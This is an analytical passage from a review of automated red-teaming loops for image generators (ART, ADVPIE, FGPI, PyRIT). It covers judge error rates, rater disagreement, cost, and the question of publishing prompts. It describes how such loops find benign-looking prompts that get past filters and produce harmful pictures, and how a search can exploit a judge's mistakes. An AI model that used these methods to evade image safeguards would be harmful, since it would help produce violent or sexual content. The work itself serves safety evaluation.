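ART and FGPI treat a prompt or image as harmful if any detector flags it. Extra prompt detectors therefore make success harder, because each one may reject the prompt, while extra image detectors make it easier, because each one may flag the image.

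Suppose six image detectors each raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless pictures, independently of one another. Then 11% of harmless pictures would trigger at least one detector. If each prompt produces five pictures and one flagged picture makes it a success, 45% of prompts that produce only harmless pictures would count as successes.

ART's judges did much better than that on ordinary photo captions, where they raised 24 alarms, half of them from Q16. But everyday scenes are an easy test. A red-teaming run produces gloomy and dramatic pictures, which probably cause more false alarms.

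Three of ART's image judges had also filtered its training data. Li and colleagues added three more so that the system wouldn't simply learn to trigger the original ones. But a picture counts as a success if any one judge flags it, so this precaution can't work for pictures, since the new judges can't remove successes counted by the original ones. A proper check would count only the pictures that the new judges flag.

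The rule does make sense, because Q16 and the built-in safety filter detect different things and either one alone would miss some harmful images. ART's violence prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 1,185 pictures, on which Q16 raised 400 alarms and the safety filter raised 24. For sexual content, Q16 had its lowest count of any category (99 alarms on 1,015 pictures) and the safety filter had its highest (78).

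### The same pictures, different verdicts

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ADVPIE's success rate is 57.8% when measured with Gemma3-4B, 45.4% with LLaVA Guard and 1.7% with SafeSearch. Ma and colleagues attribute the low SafeSearch rate to the tool's cautious detection and its narrow scope, which is mainly adult content and violence.

Scope can't be the main reason, because the gap is just as wide inside those two categories. For violence on the commercial API, ADVPIE scores 48.0% under Gemma and 1.7% under SafeSearch. For sexual content on the safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, it scores 37.7% under Gemma and 3.5% under SafeSearch. Most of the difference must come from how severe a picture has to be before SafeSearch flags it.

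Gemma and LLaVA Guard look closer on average, but the averages hide large differences between categories. These are ADVPIE's success rates on the safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Category | Gemma3-4B | LLaVA Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 18.9% | 18.8% |
| Self-harm | 33.1% | 6.1% |
| Spam | 36.8% | 54.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 30.5% | 24.7% |

Self-harm ranks as the model's fifth-worst category out of 11 with Gemma as the judge, but as the safest with LLaVA Guard. The other three systems show the same gap, so it comes from the judges rather than from something specific to ADVPIE's prompts.

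### What judge errors do to a success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues use them to calculate what a test will report on average:

measured rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

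Suppose 10% of prompts really succeed, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. Out of 1,000 prompts, the judge correctly counts 90 of the 100 successes but also counts 180 of the 900 failures as successes. The measured success rate is 27%, and only a third of the counted successes are real.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of counted successes that are real |
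|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 1% | 21% | 4% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% |
| 90% | 83% | 98% |

The distortion is worst when the target model is fairly safe. If a developer fixed nine tenths of the faults, cutting the true rate from 10% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 27% to 21%.

If the tester knows both error rates, the formula also works backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

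For the example above, (0.27 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) gives back 10%. This correction works only if the error rates were measured on the same kind of pictures, and a judge may make different mistakes on different systems' output.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge makes two equally safe target models look different. Both models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has a true-positive rate of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second, so it flags the second model's outputs more often.

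The same can happen when a test compares prompt writers. If the judge mistakes ketchup for blood, a prompt writer that often mentions ketchup will trigger more false alarms than one that never does. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target model and each red-teaming method.

### How often judges agree with people

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three image judges with human labels on 400 generated pictures. Two people labelled each picture and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety filter matched their labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a detector from the *Unsafe Diffusion* project on 73.5%, and a moderation API on 89.2%. ART and FGPI both use the safety filter as one of their judges, and they apparently also use the *Unsafe Diffusion* detector.

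These percentages can't be used in the formula, because they mix missed harms with false alarms. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) separates the two for a VLM judge and reports a true-positive rate of 93.7% with no false positives. However, the researchers kept only the pictures on which all three annotators agreed. The rates therefore cover pictures on which a judge should do well and leave out the disputed ones, where its errors matter.

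Models do worse in tests that include the hard cases, although the best examples of such tests use chatbots' answers to prompts with pictures, not generated images. *MSTS* (2025) compared the judgments of eight models, all now old, with human labels on 4,000 answers. GPT-4o found 91% of the unsafe answers, but only 19% of the answers it flagged were actually unsafe. For the best model, that figure was 53%.

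*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with newer judges. On harmful prompts, a majority vote of automated judges worked reasonably well, with a false-positive rate of 10.0% and a miss rate of 18.3%. On benign prompts, the judges flagged 352 answers as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as people did. The table above shows the same pattern, in which most flags are false alarms when few answers are actually harmful.

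The most relevant comparison for red-teaming image generators is still the one by Kharlapenko and colleagues, in which a judge tuned to human ratings rejected most of the rebuilt FGPI's successes.

A human check of an automated judge needs to include pictures that the judge passed as well as pictures that it flagged, or it can't measure how often the judge misses harmful ones. The design in *FVH-Bench* (2026) covers 300 pictures from 11 image generators, chosen from across the range of automated scores. Three raters assess each picture, in random order, without knowing which generator produced it, how the automated judge scored it or what the other raters thought.

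### ADVPIE's human evaluation

Ma and colleagues had three trained annotators judge 220 prompt-image pairs for each of four red-teaming systems on each of four open models, 3,520 pairs in total. The annotators decided whether the prompt would look benign to a human moderator and whether the picture was harmful. ADVPIE's success rate depends heavily on how many of them had to agree:

| Target model | All three | At least two | At least one |
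|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 34.0% |
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.0% | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 2.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |

The 12.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemma's 57.8% are not directly comparable, because the annotators judged one picture at a time, whereas the automated test counts a prompt as a success if any of its three pictures is harmful. The gap therefore does not show that Gemma is wrong about four successes in five. If each picture had an independent 12% chance of being harmful, 32% of prompts would succeed. Conversely, a 57.8% success rate per prompt corresponds to a rate between 25% and 57.8% per picture, depending on how alike the three pictures are.

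The annotators also judged the prompts in place of the moderation service, so some failures may be cases where they didn't consider the prompt benign. Ma and colleagues don't explain how they picked the pairs, either. The results would mean something quite different if they chose only pictures that Gemma had already flagged instead of sampling at random. Gemma probably flags images as harmful too readily, but measuring by how much would require its verdicts on the same 3,520 pairs.

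The table also shows that the annotators agreed only a little more often than chance would produce, even though they had discussed examples beforehand to reach a shared interpretation. Assuming that each annotator's two decisions together made a success or a failure, the figures imply a Fleiss' kappa between 0.16 and 0.27, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

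The human ratings support ADVPIE's ranking. By majority vote, it succeeded about twice as often as the next best system on FLUX.1-schnell and on the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 2.5 times as often on the tuned 2.1. When all three annotators had to agree, its lead almost vanished, and it tied with ART on the tuned 2.1. Ma and colleagues conclude that ADVPIE's prompts look benign and reliably produce harmful pictures, but a majority-vote success rate of 11% to 15% is hard to call reliable.

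### Prompts that only look benign to a filter

Misjudging the prompt matters as much as misjudging the picture. Besides the bloody prompts in the run about the doctor's visit, Ma and colleagues present a DALL·E 3 prompt as an example of hidden harm, although it explicitly asks for gore and blood.

FGPI has a similar problem. The successful violence prompt that Xu and colleagues print describes what most readers would recognise as domestic violence, and all three text detectors passed it. ART's four prompt judges each flagged between one and ten of 255 violence prompts. Several of these text judges are toxicity classifiers, so calm wording can get past them, as it could in FLIRT.

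Harmful prompts that the prompt judge mistakes for benign make up a larger share of the successes than of the prompts it passes, because an openly violent prompt is more likely to produce a violent picture. Suppose a system writes 100 prompts, of which 80 are benign and 20 openly harmful, and the judge passes all the benign ones and 8 of the harmful ones. If, of those that pass, 10% of the benign prompts and 90% of the harmful ones produce a harmful picture, the test counts about 15 successes, and about 7 of them come from openly harmful prompts. The judge was wrong about only 8 prompts in 100, but nearly half the successes are not the kind of fault the test is meant to find.

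A simple remedy is to show people the successful prompts without the pictures and ask what they would expect to see. If most expect a bloody scene, the prompt isn't benign, whatever the filter returned. Ma and colleagues had annotators judge the prompts but reported only the combined result, so the share of prompts the annotators rejected is unknown.

### When the judge also guides the search

FLIRT, FGPI and ADVPIE each count successes with a judge that also steers the search. ART does not use its judges during the search, although it used some of them to filter its training data.

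The search may find pictures that the judge misclassifies and produce more like them. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary pictures would then no longer apply.

A second judge that took no part in the search can test for this. If ADVPIE had learned to exploit Gemma's particular mistakes, its success rate should fall further than ART's when LLaVA Guard replaces Gemma, because neither model guided ART. The published rates allow this comparison. The table gives the LLaVA Guard rate as a percentage of the Gemma rate:

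| Target model | ADVPIE | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 79% | 76% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 85% | 72% |
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 81% | 74% |
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 73% | 69% |
| Stable Diffusion API | 75% | 75% |

ADVPIE keeps at least as much of its success rate as ART does on every model, so there is no sign that it exploits errors specific to Gemma. It could still exploit errors that Gemma and LLaVA Guard share.

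Different vision-language models (VLMs) may make the same mistakes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) examines image generators that draw 16 pictures and let a VLM pick the one that best fits the prompt. People found more errors in the picked pictures than a VLM judge did. A second judge from a different model family made the same kind of mistake, though less badly, and so did a larger one from the original family. The study also used a judge built on an object detector, which shared nothing with the model that picked the pictures.

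That work concerns how well pictures follow prompts, but VLM judges can also make the same mistakes about social harms. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), people and two models from different families, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, rated generated pictures for how stereotyped they were. Both models gave 4.00 to a picture of a woman with hunting trophies on her office wall, while people gave it 0.42.

Requiring two judges to agree isn't a dependable fix either. In *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), a VLM judge with 4 billion parameters, the same size as ADVPIE's critic, chose among generated pictures for 300 prompts about particular cultures and barely beat random choice. Keeping only the decisions that a weaker second judge agreed with preserved the wrong ones. Keeping only those that stayed the same when the pictures were reordered worked much better, but with an 8-billion-parameter judge, that filter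 mostly threw away good decisions.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller effect from overlap in their chatbot experiment. When a separate model chose the most promising of many answers, the success rate was only modestly lower than when the final judge chose. But in the study they were repeating, the separate model had the same kind of training as the judge, on data from the same source, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes.

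A stronger test for a red-teaming loop would track how often the second judge confirms the guiding judge's alarms in each round. If the rate falls from 80% in the first round to 40% in the tenth, the loop is learning to exploit the guiding judge's errors. The second judge should be as different as possible from the first, and people should check a sample from both early and late rounds.

### When people disagree

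Human labels are the usual standard for testing a judge, but people also disagree about what is harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement with a dataset called DIVE. They took 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, favouring pairs on which the original raters had disagreed. The 637 new raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each pair for harmfulness on a five-point scale.

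Agreement between the raters was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the pairs were chosen for being disputed. The raters' demographic groups explained a fairly small part of the disagreement. The probability that a woman's rating was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with white raters, it was 0.57.

Small differences between groups of raters can still change a verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, about the size of many real safety evaluations. Of the 450 pairs about bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would probably flag 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would pass. A test with raters from a single background would miss such cases without any sign of it.

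In the same dataset, the share of pairs judged unsafe depends heavily on the rule for combining verdicts. By majority vote, the five trained raters from Adversarial Nibbler called 24% of the pairs unsafe. LLaVA Guard flagged 34%, and ShieldGemma, Google's earlier safety model, flagged 25%. A tester who counts a pair as unsafe only when all three agree gets a rate of 9%, while one who counts a pair when any of the three flags it gets 49%.

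All three missed many of the pairs about bias that the more varied raters considered harmful. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters did even worse as a substitute for these raters. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.024 with theirs, which rose to about 0.23 when the model received a description of the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. No model could fully match raters who contradict one another, but 0.024 is almost no correlation. ADVPIE's critic is a model of the same family and size, so it may also judge poorly, at least on disputed pictures.

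Improving the critic's image recognition won't settle which images are harmful. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared how people from different cultures responded to pairs of generated pictures that differed only in a cultural detail. They largely agreed on what the pictures showed, but their evaluations had a correlation of -0.12, so one group's did not predict the other's.

Classifiers inherit these differences from the people who labelled their training data. Li and colleagues note that mostly North American raters labelled the data for Q16, while three researchers from Asia labelled the data for a fine-tuned version that ART also uses. On ART's violence pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original raised 400 alarms and the fine-tuned version 248. On the harassment pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, the fine-tuned version raised more, 404 compared with 335. Neither is simply stricter. (The two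 also learned from different pictures, which may explain some of the difference.)

A tester can at least show the disagreement. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for training safety models, combines the verdicts of three judge models into five levels instead of two. These run from "safe core", where all three judges agree that the content is safe, through three degrees of dispute to "unsafe core". A red-teaming report could use the same scale to separate the successes that nearly everyone accepts from those that depend on who judges them. For ADVPIE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unanimous successes would make up 3% of the pairs that people rated, and disputed ones another 33.5%.

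## Cost, refusals and use by developers

Developers can use a red-teaming loop regularly only if they can afford to rerun it whenever the target model changes. ART and ADVPIE each ran on four graphics processors (GPUs), which is modest equipment for AI research.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ART's critic in 14.6 hours and its prompt writer in 7.4 hours, on four RTX A6000 cards. This training only has to be done once, because the same two models can test any image generator. The 22 hours don't include the time Llama 3 and the trained critic took to write the training data. ADVPIE requires none of this time because its models need no training.

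Both papers report about 20 seconds per round, but ART's figure includes generating the image and ADVPIE's doesn't. At that speed, 50 rounds take about 17 minutes. The table extends the calculation to each system's main test.

| | ART | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22 hours | None |
| A 50-round run | 17 minutes | 17 minutes, plus drawing 150 pictures |
| Main test on one open model | 35 runs of 50 rounds, 10 hours | 330 runs of 20 rounds, 37 hours |
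| Pictures not included in that time | About 7,800, for the final count | Up to 19,800 |

If each picture took five seconds, the extra pictures would add about 11 hours to ART's test and 28 hours to ADVPIE's. In the longer experiment, ADVPIE's success rate levelled off only around round 250. Running all 330 seeds for 250 rounds would take 19 days on the same equipment, not counting the time to generate the pictures.

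Neither paper reports how much of the 20 seconds the critic takes and how much the prompt writer takes, so the extra time needed for a written critique is unknown. FLIRT's two small classifiers almost certainly take less time than a critic that writes several hundred words.

Human review takes far longer than the loop. The professional raters for Adversarial Nibbler spent a little over five minutes on each pair of prompt and image, long enough for ART to complete 15 rounds. At that pace, having five people each check all 1,004 of ART's successes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take more than 400 hours in total, so checking a random sample would be more practical.

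### One picture at a time

ART's critic can take in only one picture at a time. Suppose a prompt about a woman in a downpour produces a red umbrella in one picture out of five. The single picture ART generates in that round will lack the umbrella 80% of the time. The critic then recommends changes to a prompt that already works, and the next prompt may be worse.

Generating more pictures lowers this risk, but for rare faults it takes a great many. The table assumes that each picture is equally likely to show the fault, independently of the others.

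| Share of pictures with the fault | Chance that one picture misses it | Chance that three miss it | Chance that five miss it | Pictures needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 299 |

ART generates five extra pictures per prompt, which makes the final count more complete, but it generates them too late to guide the search. ADVPIE picks the most harmful of three pictures in every round, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge slows the evaluation. Picking one picture also hides how reliable a prompt is, because a prompt that produces a red umbrella in one of three pictures can give the prompt writer the same picture as a prompt that produces it every time.

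Many newer vision-language models accept several pictures in one request. A critic built on one could report that two of the three umbrellas were black, and the prompt writer could then try to make the red one more likely. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could combine information from several pictures or summarise them for the prompt writer.

### Models that refuse to take part

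A prompt writer has to produce text that leads to harmful pictures, and many commercial models refuse to do that. Li and colleagues tried several models for writing ART's training advice, and most refused because the harm categories broke their usage rules. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 all refused to act as ADVPIE's prompt writer, but they don't report how often each one refused. They cite a 2024 version of Claude Opus, so newer models may behave differently.

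All four systems use small open models in the loop, with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, because of refusals and perhaps for other reasons. Results from such small models are weak evidence about what a stronger critic would add. A stronger critic would probably misread fewer pictures and give more specific reasons, but a stronger prompt writer that also received the picture might need less help from a critic.

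Researchers could test a stronger critic without solving the refusal problem by using a commercial model as the critic and keeping LLaVA as the prompt writer. The commercial model might not refuse, because ADVPIE's critic only has to describe a picture, rate it and explain the rating, which is much closer to judging than to writing harmful prompts. Commercial models have already been used in this field, with GPT-4o writing ADVPIE's harmless seed prompts and Kharlapenko and colleagues using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge pictures.

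Replacing ADVPIE's prompt writer with a commercial model would be harder, even if the model didn't refuse the task, because commercial services generally don't offer the control over each token that ADVPIE's word weighting needs. Removing the weighting cut ADVPIE's success rate by about a third, so a stronger prompt writer would have to make up that loss before it improved the results.

Refusals also depend on how a tester gets access to a model. The documentation for PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit, includes a page titled *Red Teaming Attack (Multi-Turn)*, with sample runs from May 2026 in which an OpenAI model wrote the prompts. Microsoft specifies that the prompt writer needs access to a model "without serious content moderation". The page doesn't identify the model or give its refusal rate, but the example shows that a commercial model can sometimes write the prompts. A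 company that tests its own products can probably arrange such access more easily than a university group.

### What OpenAI's system cards describe

OpenAI has published system cards, reports on a model's risks and safeguards, for several of its image generators. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) accompanied the release of 4o image generation, a successor to DALL·E 3. OpenAI first had outside red teamers try to get past the model's safeguards by hand. It then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and used it to check the safeguards again.

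That test checks whether the system produces forbidden pictures and whether it refuses too much. The success rates for FLIRT, ART, FGPI and ADVPIE cover only harmful pictures, so a developer who used one of those rates alone could improve it by blocking more requests, including harmless ones.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives results for prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Repeating the judgment reduces random errors but can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

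OpenAI tested a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools to improve the picture. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden pictures whose request the prompt check missed | 156 (5.0%) | 242 (3.5%) |
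| Forbidden pictures that both checks missed | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

The third row is close to the success condition for a red-teaming loop, with OpenAI's prompt check as the prompt judge and its grader as the image judge. The match is inexact because some of the requests that the prompt check missed may have been openly harmful. The image check caught 83% of the pictures in this row in standard mode and 76% in thinking mode. Tests on open models without safety filters don't include this final check.

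In the later card for Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.64% of the test prompts led the baseline, Images 2.0, to produce an unsafe picture that the safeguards missed. That is nearly twice the rate in the Images 2.0 card, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed between the two tests. The newer models' rates of 1.09% and 1.41% are lower, but neither difference from the baseline is statistically significant.

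OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe tests with prepared prompts but do not mention a model that rewrites a prompt after examining the picture. OpenAI may use such a loop without describing it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* also lists a card for Images 2.6. Amazon is a clearer example of a developer using a loop, since it adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models.

A fixed set has the advantage of testing every version of a model on the same prompts. A developer could get some benefits of both approaches by running a loop on the current model and adding the confirmed successes to the fixed set, as OpenAI did with its red teamers' conversations. But prompts that a loop found on one version are likely to work best on that version, so the next version may look safer than it is. The developer would need to rerun the loop on each new version.

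### The loop in Microsoft's PyRIT

PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of scripts for Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft (2024) reported that PyRIT shortened one exercise on a Copilot system from weeks to hours.

The toolkit includes a loop much like the ones in the research papers. In Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*, a chat model writes the prompts, and a scorer checks each response against the objective and provides feedback. The loop stops when it succeeds or reaches a limit, ten turns by default.

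When the target is an image generator, a vision-language model scores each image "true" or "false" and gives a written reason. In Microsoft's harmless example, the objective is a picture of a raccoon pirate as a Spanish baker. The scorer returns "true", with a written reason that lists the raccoon's pirate clothing, the bread and the Spanish flags.

The scorer's reason for its score can go back to the prompt writer. According to PyRIT's reference pages, this is the only written feedback available to the prompt writer when the target doesn't respond in text. If a content filter blocks the request, the prompt writer receives a message about the block instead.

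Developers can already get written critique from PyRIT, but its documentation contains little evidence of how much the critique helps. In the sample run with an image generator, the first prompt succeeded after about a minute, so the prompt writer never had to use feedback.

The sample run also has no prompt judge. The scorer checks only whether the picture meets the objective, so an openly harmful prompt counts as a success if the picture does, as in FLIRT's main experiment. A developer looking for harmless prompts that produce harmful pictures would have to check the prompts separately.

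Microsoft calls this loop a simple algorithm and says two others in the toolkit, Crescendo and Tree of Attacks, are always more effective. But the simple loop doesn't need to change the target's conversation history, so it works with more kinds of target, including image generators that take a single prompt and keep no conversation.

PyRIT has a setting for using the score as feedback. Turning it off for half the runs would be an inexpensive test of whether feedback helps at all. To isolate the effect of the written reason, a developer would need to change the feedback so that half the runs received only "true" or "false".

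### Whether to publish the prompts

Li and colleagues released ART's three datasets and its trained models. They argue that the datasets can help others build better red-teaming systems, and that finding faults before release lets developers reduce the risk. They also warn that someone could use the datasets to cause harm. They call for safeguards against leaks, but their discussion of these risks doesn't describe any limits on access.

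Ma and colleagues take a more cautious position in their ADVPIE paper, writing that they "do not release the implicit prompt or harmful image examples". Yet the paper's first figure includes six prompts, and the appendix contains sequences of prompts from three runs. They report that every prompt in two of those runs got past the commercial service's filters. They may mean only that they are withholding the full collection, but the statement as written doesn't match the paper.

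Withholding the collection also offers limited protection because the code is public. Anyone with suitable GPUs could run it to produce new prompts.

The strongest argument for ART's more open approach is that later researchers could reuse its data and models. Xu and colleagues used ART's meta dataset to train and test FGPI, and Ma and colleagues ran ART's models unchanged as a comparison for ADVPIE. Kharlapenko and colleagues, by contrast, had to rebuild FGPI from its description, so they couldn't be sure their version matched the original.

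The main argument against publication is that prompts often work on several models, and not every model can be fixed. A company that hosts an image generator can update its filters for all users at once, but when a developer releases a safer version of an open model, people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded. Li and colleagues point out that the Stable Diffusion models they tested have millions of downloads a month.

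The prompts in ART's meta dataset were already on a public website, but the dataset saves a malicious user the work of filtering up to 81,000 search results to find them. ART's trained models pose a further risk because they can keep writing new prompts.

Publishing the prompts can also weaken later tests, because developers may train their models on them. This fixes those cases but not necessarily the underlying fault, so a good result on the same prompts would be weak evidence of how a model handles new ones.

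Researchers could publish much of the evidence without the prompts. Results for each seed and round would show whether a loop improves or only repeats itself, and each judge's verdicts would show where the judges disagree. Researchers could give the prompts to the affected developers and to others who agree to keep them private. Outsiders could then check whether the prompts look benign, which they can't do from the counts in OpenAI's system cards.
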